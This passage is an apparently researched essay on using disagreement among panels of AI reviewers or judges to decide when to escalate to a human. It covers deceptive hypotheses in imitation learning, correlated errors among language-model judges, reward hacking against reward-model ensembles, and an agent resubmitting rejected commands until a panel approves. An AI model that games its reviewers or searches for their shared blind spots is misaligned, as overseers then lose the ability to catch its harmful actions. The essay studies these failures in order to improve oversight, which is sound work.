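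Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about how much prior weight the honest hypothesis would get. Under a prior that favours short programs, each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's weight. If the honest hypothesis is 100 bits longer than a deceptive one, it starts with 2^100 times less weight. Cohen expected the honest hypothesis to be shorter, because a deceptive one has to compute what the demonstrator would do and also determine when to deviate. Christiano pointed out that a program can be shorter than one it runs, for instance by generating the longer program first.

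Vanessa Kosoy, who had published similar methods, sketched an algorithm for a demonstrator whose choices involve no randomness. If the malicious hypotheses have total weight at most ε and the true hypothesis has weight at least δ, the number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. Christiano agreed with the sketch but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ, which nobody has measured, is 2^100 or more.

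Another commenter, Koen Holtman, showed that safety can depend on the choice of α. Suppose there are 10 billion hypotheses of equal weight, and all the false ones give good recommendations until they recommend the same harmful action at the same moment. With α = 10^(−4), the program retains only 10,000 hypotheses. The true one is probably not among them, so the program does the harm without asking. With α = 10^(−11), it retains them all and asks. Deceptive hypotheses can therefore cause harm by outnumbering the true one, even if none of them has more weight.

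Evan Hubinger doubted that the method would carry over to neural networks. Ordinary training searches for one model that works well instead of tracking many candidates, and models from the same training process tend to behave alike. Vlad Mikulik worried that a whole ensemble of networks might share the same errors. Cohen agreed that it might, and claimed a solution only for ideal Bayesian reasoning, the exact calculation of weights described above. Cohen is still optimistic about imitation itself. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that advanced imitators of humans could cause extinction, including the one from deceptive models.

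### Guarding against the most alarming hypothesis

If every retained hypothesis predicts that the developer would take a foolish risk, the imitating program takes it too. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that estimates harm directly. They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories of the world, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Even if the majority is wrong about a danger, the committee's highest estimate of harm is at least as high as that of the member who is right. So the guardrail blocks an action if the highest estimate is above a set limit.

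The guardrail selects its theories by the same rule with α that the imitating program uses. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every proposed action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any retained theory.

Suppose A, B and C are now theories with the same weights as before, and the probability of harm under them is 1%, 2% and 40%, respectively. The weighted average is 9.1%, which is below a limit of 10%, but the guardrail uses the 40% and blocks the action. It would also block an action if the probability were 40% under all three theories, even though they would agree. It would allow an action if the probabilities were 1%, 2% and 5%, however much the theories differed about its other effects.

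This rule can be excessively cautious, because a single odd theory that fits the data can block harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues tested it in a simulated game in which a program chose among ten options for a reward, and the machine exploded if the reward was too high. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, where the program could still get much done, it did only about as well as a guardrail based on the weighted average.

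Later designs also try to let a program do better than the person it learns from. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a reward-seeking program should avoid anything the human "mightn't do". *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that normally earns rewards between 0 and 1 but treats a very large loss as possible. In unfamiliar situations, this possibility lowers the reward the agent expects. When the expected reward falls below a threshold, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor, without any vote among hypotheses. The agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all of the time. Its own choices also never cause a new kind of event before a mentor's choices have, provided that the event is simple enough to describe.

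In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) replace the list of theories with one trained model that estimates harm. They prove that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that both are small, because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently over many questions and nothing in the training rewards this. This is a plausibility argument rather than a measurement. The guarantee also doesn't cover interacting predictors.

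### From hypotheses to a panel of models

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives the closest result for an actual panel. Its algorithm uses k models, at least s of which are assumed to be safe, though it isn't known which. It draws a candidate output from a randomly chosen model and finds the probability that each model assigns to that output. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R rejected candidates it abstains, and a developer could have it call a human at that point. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

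With s = 1 and R = 1, the chance of each output is the lowest probability that any model gives it. This is the same rule the imitating program uses, except that the panel abstains where the program would ask a question. A panel that follows this rule is at least as safe as its safest member, even if the other members are working together. Unlike Cohen and colleagues' theorem, this guarantee doesn't require any member to match a human exactly. But if every model is unsafe, the panel is too, and a single hostile model can make it abstain every time.

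Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images from three sources, two ordinary and one that hid a credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would give a tampered image a third of the time. With s = 2, the algorithm returned no tampered images in 30 trials. It abstained in 37% of trials at R = 1 and in none at R = 4. The test was easy because the tampering source gave its own images a probability of 1 and all others 0.

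Long texts are a more serious problem because two harmless language models seldom give similar probabilities to the same long answer, so the algorithm would nearly always abstain. Limiting the output to "approve" or "reject" avoids this, so the method suits reviewing actions better than writing text. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), excludes models that it identifies as unsafe for a given task. But mistakenly excluding a safe model could remove the only panel member that would have objected.

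Most panels in use don't follow rules like these. Wawer and Chudziak counted a 4–1 vote as agreement, a rule that would override the true hypothesis whenever it alone disagreed. The single-flag rule in Tiered Agentic Oversight is closer to the theorem's, except that the next tier can send the case back.

A panel of language models also doesn't usually learn from the answers it gets. In the example, though, two replies from the developer were enough to remove A and B. Three language models that wrongly approve a deletion will probably approve the next one too, and if they disagree, they will probably keep disagreeing on similar cases. Unless the developer retrains or reweights them, there is no reason to expect the number of questions to fall as the theorem predicts.

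Another difference is that the hypotheses predict what one particular person would do, whereas reviewers usually judge whether an action looks acceptable under their instructions. Three reviewers could all misjudge what the user had agreed to, as Anthropic's single reviewer sometimes did, even if none of them were deceptive.

The theorem assumes a list of hypotheses long enough to include the true one, while a panel has perhaps three or five members, which often share much of their training data. Adding a sixth reviewer helps only if it would object to a harmful action that the other five approve, and the usual ways of choosing reviewers don't ensure this.

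## The case against: models that are wrong together

Critics of disagreement as a trigger doubt that one language model will often object to a harmful action that the others approve. A few companies supply most of the models, which learn from much the same public text and go through similar training afterwards. A human sees the case when one model makes a chance error that the others avoid, but not when all the models have learned the same mistake. On this view, disagreement works best for catching chance errors, which need a human least because a second attempt might fix them anyway.

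### What correlation does to the catch rate

Take again two judges that each err on 10% of yes-or-no cases, where disagreement catches 90% of the first judge's errors if the two err independently. Real judges have *correlated errors*, meaning errors that fall on the same cases more often than independent errors would. The correlation ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges err on exactly the same cases. When each judge errs at rate p, both are wrong with probability

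p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

If each judge has an error rate of p = 0.1 and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.39, a realistic value for language models, the probability that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.0351 = 0.0451. The second judge therefore shares about 45% of the first judge's errors, and disagreement reveals only the other 55% or so.

In general, the catch rate is (1 − p)(1 − ρ) and the false alarm rate is p(1 − ρ). Correlation reduces both by the same factor, so the false alarm rate in the example also drops, from 10% to about 6%. The human gets fewer cases, but the first judge is still wrong in half of them, so a developer who looks only at the share of escalated cases that are errors can't detect the correlation. The harm is in the cases on which the judges agree, where shared errors rise from 1% of all cases to 4.5%.

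### How many votes a panel is worth

For a larger panel, score each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0, and average the scores of k judges. If each judge's score has variance σ² and every pair of judges has correlation ρ, the average has variance

σ² · (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

The average of m independent judges has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

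However many judges a developer adds at a given positive correlation, m stays below 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer. The models got between 28% and 36% of the pairs wrong, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The nine models were therefore worth

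9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

independent votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. With the same error rates but independent errors, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. On 29 of the 51, they also gave the same wrong label. These unanimous errors make up 9% of the 319 pairs on which the panel was unanimous, compared with about 0.02% expected if errors were independent. In about half of the errors on the 51 pairs, a judge labeled the pair a contradiction when most people saw none.

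Some of these errors may be a matter of interpretation, since Kohli drew a third of the pairs from those the human labellers disagreed on most. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the labellers agreed.

A panel worth two votes can still flag most of its errors through disagreement. The majority verdict was wrong on 280 pairs, and the models were split on about 251 of those. Escalating every split would have caught about 90% of the majority's errors, but it would also have sent the human about 60% of the pairs that the majority got right. Requiring two or three dissenters would reduce the false alarm rate but miss more of the errors that most models share.

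*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote got 84.3% right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weak models also lowered the vote's accuracy, since the least accurate one scored only 57.7%.

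However, all 15 models failed on just five questions, which matters more for escalation. The majority was wrong on about 48, so escalating whenever any model dissented would have flagged at least 43 of these, along with roughly 160 questions that the majority got right. Even the five shared failures may be partly due to flaws in the benchmark. One question depended on a document that the models did not have, and another concerned a point on which legal doctrine is divided.

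Voting sometimes helps despite the correlation. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online shopping were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any of its members. But *SLMJury* (2026) tested ten panels of three small models, and the best panel beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

### Better models, more similar mistakes

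The evidence so far suggests that models' errors become more correlated as the models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both miss a multiple-choice question choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched more often on both leaderboards. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture.

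Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. The measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, so two models that barely prefer the same answer count as less alike than two that are certain of it. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

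They also had nine AI judges mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after correcting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. A reviewer may therefore be too lenient towards an agent that resembles it, even if they are different models.

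More recent models also tend to be wrong together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right on 91–93% of 400 questions, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two such judges each err 8% of the time, disagreement catches about 40% of each judge's errors, compared with 92% if they were independent.

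Good models may share mistakes because they get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors fall on the same hard questions, some with tempting wrong options and some with faulty answer keys. However, difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain the shared mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each question was for weaker models, the correlation among six leading models stayed at about 0.47 on one set of questions and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But the adjustment may miss what makes questions hard for strong models in particular.

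Hossain and colleagues also tested whether training on human preferences makes judges more alike. When they trained three small models this way, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. Shared training data remains a plausible cause, but none of these experiments isolates it.

The correlation is even higher in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. All three models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes".

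But this measure makes any two sensible forecasters look alike. If both give an event a 60% chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.4, even if 60% was the best possible forecast. Part of the 0.77 therefore comes from chance outcomes that affect every forecaster's error. The human figure comes from earlier research on different questions, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks.

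### Search finds the shared errors

These measurements all use questions written without regard to the judges' weaknesses. But an agent whose plans need a panel's approval can revise a rejected plan and resubmit it. Suppose a bad command has a 5% chance of unanimous approval. If the agent rewrites the command after each rejection and each version has the same independent chance, the probability that the panel approves one within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The agent may intend no harm and only be trying to finish its task.

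*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses what happens when a system generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from a panel of judges. In the simplest version of their model, each judge's score is the sum of the answer's true quality, an error common to all the judges, and an error specific to that judge. Averaging reduces the judge-specific errors but not the common one. Disagreement among the scores reflects only the judge-specific errors.

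The judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose an answer's true quality were two points lower and every judge's error were two points higher. The scores and the disagreement among them would stay the same. Telling a good answer from one that every judge overrates requires outside information about quality or further assumptions about the errors.

Search makes the common error matter more. Leaving aside any bias that applies equally to all answers to a question, the panel overrates the winning answer on average by at most

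√(2v · log K),

where v is a bound on the spread of the panel's average error. This grows slowly. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the limit by a factor of about 1.7. Adding judges lowers v, but under equal correlations the variance of the average error never drops below ρσ².

Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a *reward model*, which predicts how much people would like an answer. This training can search very hard for high-scoring answers, so if the reward model has a blind spot, the language model may learn to exploit it. This is called *reward hacking*. Using several reward models should help as long as their blind spots differ.

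Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this idea with groups of five reward models. In some groups, the models differed in the random details of their initial training on general text. In others, they shared that training and differed only in how they later learned human preferences. Each group selected summaries, which a larger reward model compared with the original model's summaries. The selected summaries won 90% of the time when the initial training varied, 87% when only the later stage varied, and 85% when a single reward model made the selection.

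Even the most varied groups of reward models shared errors. When a model was trained for helpfulness against such a group, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Summaries from models trained for general quality doubled in length, and those from models trained for factual accuracy lost many of their numbers. Every reward model in the group gave these changes higher scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the answers far from the examples the reward models had learned from, where they all generalised wrongly in the same way.

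*UMM-RM* (2025) describes later work that reduced the computing resources such groups need, for instance by having the members share a core or by averaging their parameters. Sharing a core probably leads the members to share even more errors.

Using models from different developers doesn't remove the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on school arithmetic without showing it the answers. They rewarded it according to the probability that an evaluating model would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the model filled its solutions with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical one.

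Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators from different developers, one of them the model in training. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because most of the evaluators endorsed the same empty reasoning. Giving the evaluator the true answer in 10% of its prompts prevented the collapse, and 1% worked nearly as well. The models were small and the reward was an average, so a rule requiring unanimous approval might have delayed the collapse, but it would still approve anything that fooled every evaluator.

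In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, training against only one reward model increased disagreement among the reward models, especially between those with different initial training. This suggests keeping at least one reviewer out of an agent's training so that the reviewer's objections remain informative.

### Independent teams and frozen sensors

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In the 1980s, some hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the output most of the versions agreed on. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

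Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million test cases. The programs were good, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Students who had never worked together had made equivalent mistakes in the harder parts of the geometry. No more than eight programs failed on any one case, so any failure would have shown up as disagreement within the full set, but a group of three would have had less protection.

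Lufthansa Flight 1829 shows how a system that relies on agreement can reject a correct reading. On 5 November 2014, the Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in almost the same position. These sensors measure the angle at which air meets the wing, which the flight computers use to prevent a stall. The computers accepted the two readings that agreed and rejected the third, which came from the only working sensor. They then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent. The pilots later regained normal control by switching off part of the air data system.

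The two sensors failed together because they were exposed to the same icy conditions. The third sensor disagreed, but the majority rule discarded its reading. An AI panel that treats a 4–1 vote as agreement has the same weakness. If all three sensors had frozen at the same angle, comparing them would not have revealed the fault.

### What diversity adds

Choosing sub-agents that differ more could reduce shared errors, but changing their instructions seems to help least. When Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or added randomness to the answers, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.15 to 2.17 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94.

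A second vendor is worth having, but it may add little independence among strong models. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's panel, the difference was only about 0.05, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60. On the Colombian law questions, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet's.

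Mixing strong and weak models adds more independence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83.

This gain is less impressive for escalation than it sounds. If two judges err at rates p and q, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). The table applies this formula to a strong judge that errs 8% of the time, paired with each of three possible second judges. The error rates and correlations are close to those that Hossain and colleagues measured.

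| Second judge | Its error rate | Correlation | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and independent (ideal) | 8% | 0 | 92% | 8% |
| Strong, from another vendor | 8% | 0.56 | 40% | 4% |
| Weak | 34% | 0.07 | 55% | 33% |

The weak judge catches more errors than the strong one but raises about nine times as many false alarms. It disagrees often because it is often wrong, and the effective number of votes doesn't distinguish this kind of independence from the useful kind. Hossain and colleagues also warn that errors concentrated in a small group of judges can make majority decisions less reliable even as the average correlation falls.

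A developer can also combine different kinds of judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language models with cheaper "decision models" and found that both tend to get the same items wrong. A decision model was confident but wrong on 83 grades, and on 82 of them the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong grade. Some of the human labels may have been wrong, but using a different kind of judge did not produce independent judgements here.

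Instead of relying on labels such as vendor or method, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently models write. They collected about 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compressed the answers with ordinary software. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

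(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

For example, if two answers compress to 100 bytes each and to 160 bytes together, the distance is 0.6. Texts that share many patterns compress well together, so the distance between them is small. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the characters of each answer to estimate how much of the distance came from character frequencies alone, and removed that part.

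Pairs of models with larger distances shared fewer errors on each of ten benchmarks, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy and for differences in the meaning of the answers. The average correlation between distance and shared errors was −0.216 (uncertainty range −0.309 to −0.122). The most different pairs had about half as much shared error above chance as the most similar pairs. Differences in meaning alone showed no clear link to shared errors, so two models that express different views in open-ended answers may still fail on the same questions.

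This could help a developer compare candidate models without an answer key before building a panel. But a correlation of −0.216 is weak, accounting for roughly 5% of the variation in rank, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. Tieman and Markou compared models in pairs and did not test whether panels chosen this way perform better.

Checks that don't depend on a model's judgement are the most promising source of independence. For example, before Crane's agent deleted the database, ordinary code could have checked whether the command affected a production system and whether a backup would survive it. Such a check doesn't inherit misconceptions from training data, and rewording the request doesn't change its result. But it covers only the dangers that somebody anticipated, and different programmers can overlook the same danger, as those in Knight and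 Leveson's experiment did.

For everything else, a human has to look at some of the cases where the panel agrees. A random sample can reveal common shared errors, like the 9% in Kohli's unanimous verdicts, but rare ones are much harder to find. In the invented example at the start, the panel unanimously approved 8,491 actions, eight of them harmful. A person who reviewed 300 of these at random would have only about a one-in-four chance of seeing a harmful action.

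## The view that the kind of disagreement matters more than the amount

Wawer and Chudziak object to counting votes because the count discards the arguments behind them. Two 3–2 votes look identical even if one split comes from a misread sentence and the other from a conflict between free speech and protection from abuse. A better model might read the sentence correctly, but greater accuracy wouldn't settle how much weight to give free speech. Wawer and Chudziak therefore want a system to examine how its sub-agents disagree before it calls a human.

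Their criticism also applies to a standard way of dividing up uncertainty:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual sub-agents + disagreement between them.

The entropy of the sub-agents' combined vote can be divided into their average individual uncertainty and the disagreement between them. Researchers usually read the first as ambiguity in the case itself and the second as ignorance that better models could remove. If five sub-agents are each certain of their verdict and split 3–2, their individual uncertainty is zero, so the whole vote entropy of 0.97 bits counts as ignorance. That makes sense if they disagree about a date, but not if they disagree about values.

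### Sorting a panel's verdicts into four states

The method, *reasoning-trace divergence analysis*, uses five copies of one model, each instructed to focus on a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each copy votes independently to keep or remove a comment and writes a justification covering its interpretation, the relevant considerations, the trade-offs and its verdict.

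The system then checks whether the sub-agents agree and whether their reasoning is similar. It counts them as agreeing if at least four of the five (80%) vote the same way. It counts their reasoning as similar if the average similarity across the ten pairs of justifications is at least 0.72. The similarity of a pair is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that represent the two texts, so it is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

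The two checks produce four states, and *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, a companion paper by Wawer and Chudziak, assigns a default response to each.

| | Votes 5–0 or 4–1 | Votes 3–2 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar reasons | Convergent agreement: decide automatically | Convergent disagreement: ask a human |
| Different reasons | Divergent agreement: decide automatically, but keep the different explanations | Divergent disagreement: look for more context |

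Suppose somebody comments on a local news story: "The newcomers should leave before they wreck our schools." The harm and community-norms sub-agents vote to remove the comment, and the other three vote to keep it. The majority is 60%, so the panel disagrees. The similarity between the sub-agents' reasons, averaged over the ten pairs, is 0.76, so the reasons are similar. This is convergent disagreement, and a human decides.

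If the legal sub-agent had taken "newcomers" to mean newly hired teachers, and this had lowered its similarity to each of the other four by 0.2, the average would drop to 0.68. The state would become divergent disagreement, and the system would check the news story before asking anyone. If instead the community-norms sub-agent had voted to keep the comment, the vote would be 4–1 and the comment would stay online without review.

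### The hate-speech experiment

Wawer and Chudziak tested the method on 1,000 comments from a hate-speech collection that keeps each annotator's rating. The task was to find the quarter of comments on which the annotators disagreed most. They set the 80% threshold in advance and chose 0.72 because it worked best on 200 other comments.

The table compares the four states with six baselines. Correlation measures how closely a signal tracked the amount of human disagreement. AUROC measures how well a signal separates the most disputed quarter of comments from the rest. F1 combines the catch rate with the share of flagged comments that were among the most disputed.

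| Signal | Correlation | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sub-agent's stated confidence | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| One sub-agent's consistency over ten attempts | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Vote entropy | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Semantic entropy over ten attempts | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Average difference between justifications | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Four states | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on 200 human-labelled comments | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

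The four states improve modestly on vote entropy. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, they would catch about 42% of the disputed comments at a false alarm rate of 15%, compared with about 33% for vote entropy. They do about as well as the trained classifier but need human labels only to set the threshold.

The results for each state show where the improvement comes from.

| State | Comments | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) | Correlation within the state |
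|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent agreement | 197 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Convergent agreement | 41 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Divergent disagreement | 635 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Convergent disagreement | 127 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Human disagreement varied mostly with whether the panel agreed, which can be seen from the votes without any justifications. It averaged 0.38 when the panel agreed and 0.74 when it split. Among the splits, it was only somewhat higher when the reasons were similar (0.81) than when they differed (0.73). In an earlier study of 600 comments, *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, Wawer and Chudziak found a gap of 0.76 to 0.81 that was not statistically significant, and concluded that the four states had collapsed into two clusters. Convergent agreement is also an odd candidate for automatic decisions, because people disagreed more about those comments than about the ones the panel agreed on for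 different reasons, though there were only 41 of them.

The panel split 3–2 on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so a human who reviewed every split would see three quarters of the material. Escalating only convergent disagreement reduces this to 127 comments. But the most disputed quarter contains about 250 comments, so this rule could catch at most about half of them. The rest would depend on whether more context resolved the other 635 splits.

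The result held when Wawer and Chudziak changed the underlying model. F1 was 0.59 with GPT-5.4-Nano, 0.57 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.58 with MiniMax M3, each 0.07 to 0.09 above the score for the average difference between justifications. Changing the instructions mattered more. Removing the harm-focused sub-agent lowered F1 to 0.53, and giving all five sub-agents the same instructions lowered it to 0.50, slightly worse than the simpler measure. The method therefore detects when a verdict depends on which of the developer's chosen perspectives a sub-agent adopts, but it could miss a conflict involving a value that nobody wrote into the instructions.

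### Predicting whether the majority is right

On questions with right answers, the agents' reasons for disagreeing might show whether to trust the majority. Jiang (2026) tested this in *DISCOUQ* with five copies of Qwen3.5-27B in different roles, such as devil's advocate and systematic verifier. The copies answered 2,750 questions from four benchmarks: StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning), TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge (school science), and three subjects from MMLU.

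Whenever the vote was not unanimous, the same model read all five explanations and scored six features:

- how much evidence the two sides share
- how much new information the minority adds
- how sound the minority's argument is
- how certain the majority sounds
- how complex the reasoning is
- whether the two sides part ways early, midway or only at the conclusion

A logistic regression, fitted to questions with known answers, then combined these scores with the vote share to estimate the probability that the majority was right.

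The estimates had an average AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.770 for the vote share alone. They were better calibrated, with an average gap between estimated and actual accuracy of 3.6 percentage points instead of 8.4. The formula did equally well on average when Jiang fitted it to three benchmarks and tested it on the fourth. But on ARC-Challenge, where the panel made few errors, the vote share worked better.

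Another version of DiscoUQ replaced the model's reading of the arguments with similarity measurements like those in the hate-speech study. Its AUROC was 0.773, almost the same as for the vote share, so nearly all of the gain on factual questions came from having a model read the arguments.

A simpler method than DiscoUQ is to have the model answer the question again after reading all five explanations. On close votes, this separated right answers from wrong ones better than DiscoUQ did (AUROC 0.736 against 0.711). On MMLU, the model could answer 91% of the questions this way while staying 95% accurate, compared with 66% for DiscoUQ and 40% for the vote share. So when sub-agents disagree about facts, having the model answer again may be more useful than analyzing the disagreement.

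Jiang also found that the majority is more trustworthy when both sides cite the same evidence and differ only in their conclusions. On close StrategyQA votes, the majority was right on 60% of the 116 questions of this kind, compared with 25% of the eight questions where the two sides shared little evidence. However, shared evidence with different conclusions is close to convergent disagreement, which Wawer and Chudziak treat as the strongest reason to call a human. The findings are compatible, because a conflict of values may have no right answer for the majority to find. A developer therefore has to know whether a question is about facts or values before deciding how to respond to this kind of disagreement.

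Both studies mostly used panels built from a single model, whose members have the same blind spots. When Jiang replaced two of the five Qwen copies with a smaller Llama model, the vote share became more informative and DiscoUQ's advantage over it shrank from 0.069 to 0.023 on TruthfulQA and from 0.059 to 0.012 on StrategyQA. Mixing models may therefore provide some of the benefit of analyzing the kind of disagreement.

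Unanimous errors remain hard to detect. DiscoUQ's AUROC was only 0.59 on unanimous StrategyQA votes. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) treats different reasons behind a shared medical answer as a warning sign, whereas Wawer and Chudziak treat them as a sign of robustness. In the hate-speech data, at least, people disagreed least about cases where the answer was shared but the reasons differed.

### Disputed comments and harmful ones

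Annotators would probably all condemn a threat against a named person. Because the hate-speech experiment measured dispute, not harm, it would count the threat as undisputed and would not penalize a panel that voted to keep it. When annotators disagree, the cause may be an unclear comment or carelessness rather than a conflict of values. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their method can't tell these causes apart.

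Disagreement caused by vague rules can also look like a conflict of values. In one task in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, human annotators and models reclassified the same political texts with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the annotators rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the annotators, though two weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

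Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, found contradictions in the rules that models are meant to follow. They gave 12 leading models more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another, and over 70,000 divided most of the models. Three AI judges then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the company's published rules. All five answers broke the rules, or arguably did, on 9.7% of the requests that divided these models most and on 0.7% of those that divided them least. In some cases one rule required the models to assume good intentions and another required them to withhold risky information, so any answer would violate one of them. A human who settles such a case also needs to change the rule, or the sub-agents will keep disagreeing on similar requests.

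A developer who wants to predict which comments will divide people could ask a model directly. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models predict how annotators would split on hate speech, emotions and the quality of chatbot answers. In 95% of comparisons, asking a model what percentage of annotators would choose a label tracked human disagreement better than sampling ten answers and counting them. Wawer and Chudziak's baselines include a model's confidence in its own verdict but not its estimate of how people would split, so one direct question might predict disagreement as well as their five justifications do. However, models trained to reason towards a single correct answer were worse at predicting the split on the most divisive items.

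### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

A model's justification may not describe how it reached its verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a series of correct steps can be unrelated to what led to the conclusion. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models that rely on a hint acknowledge it less than 20% of the time.

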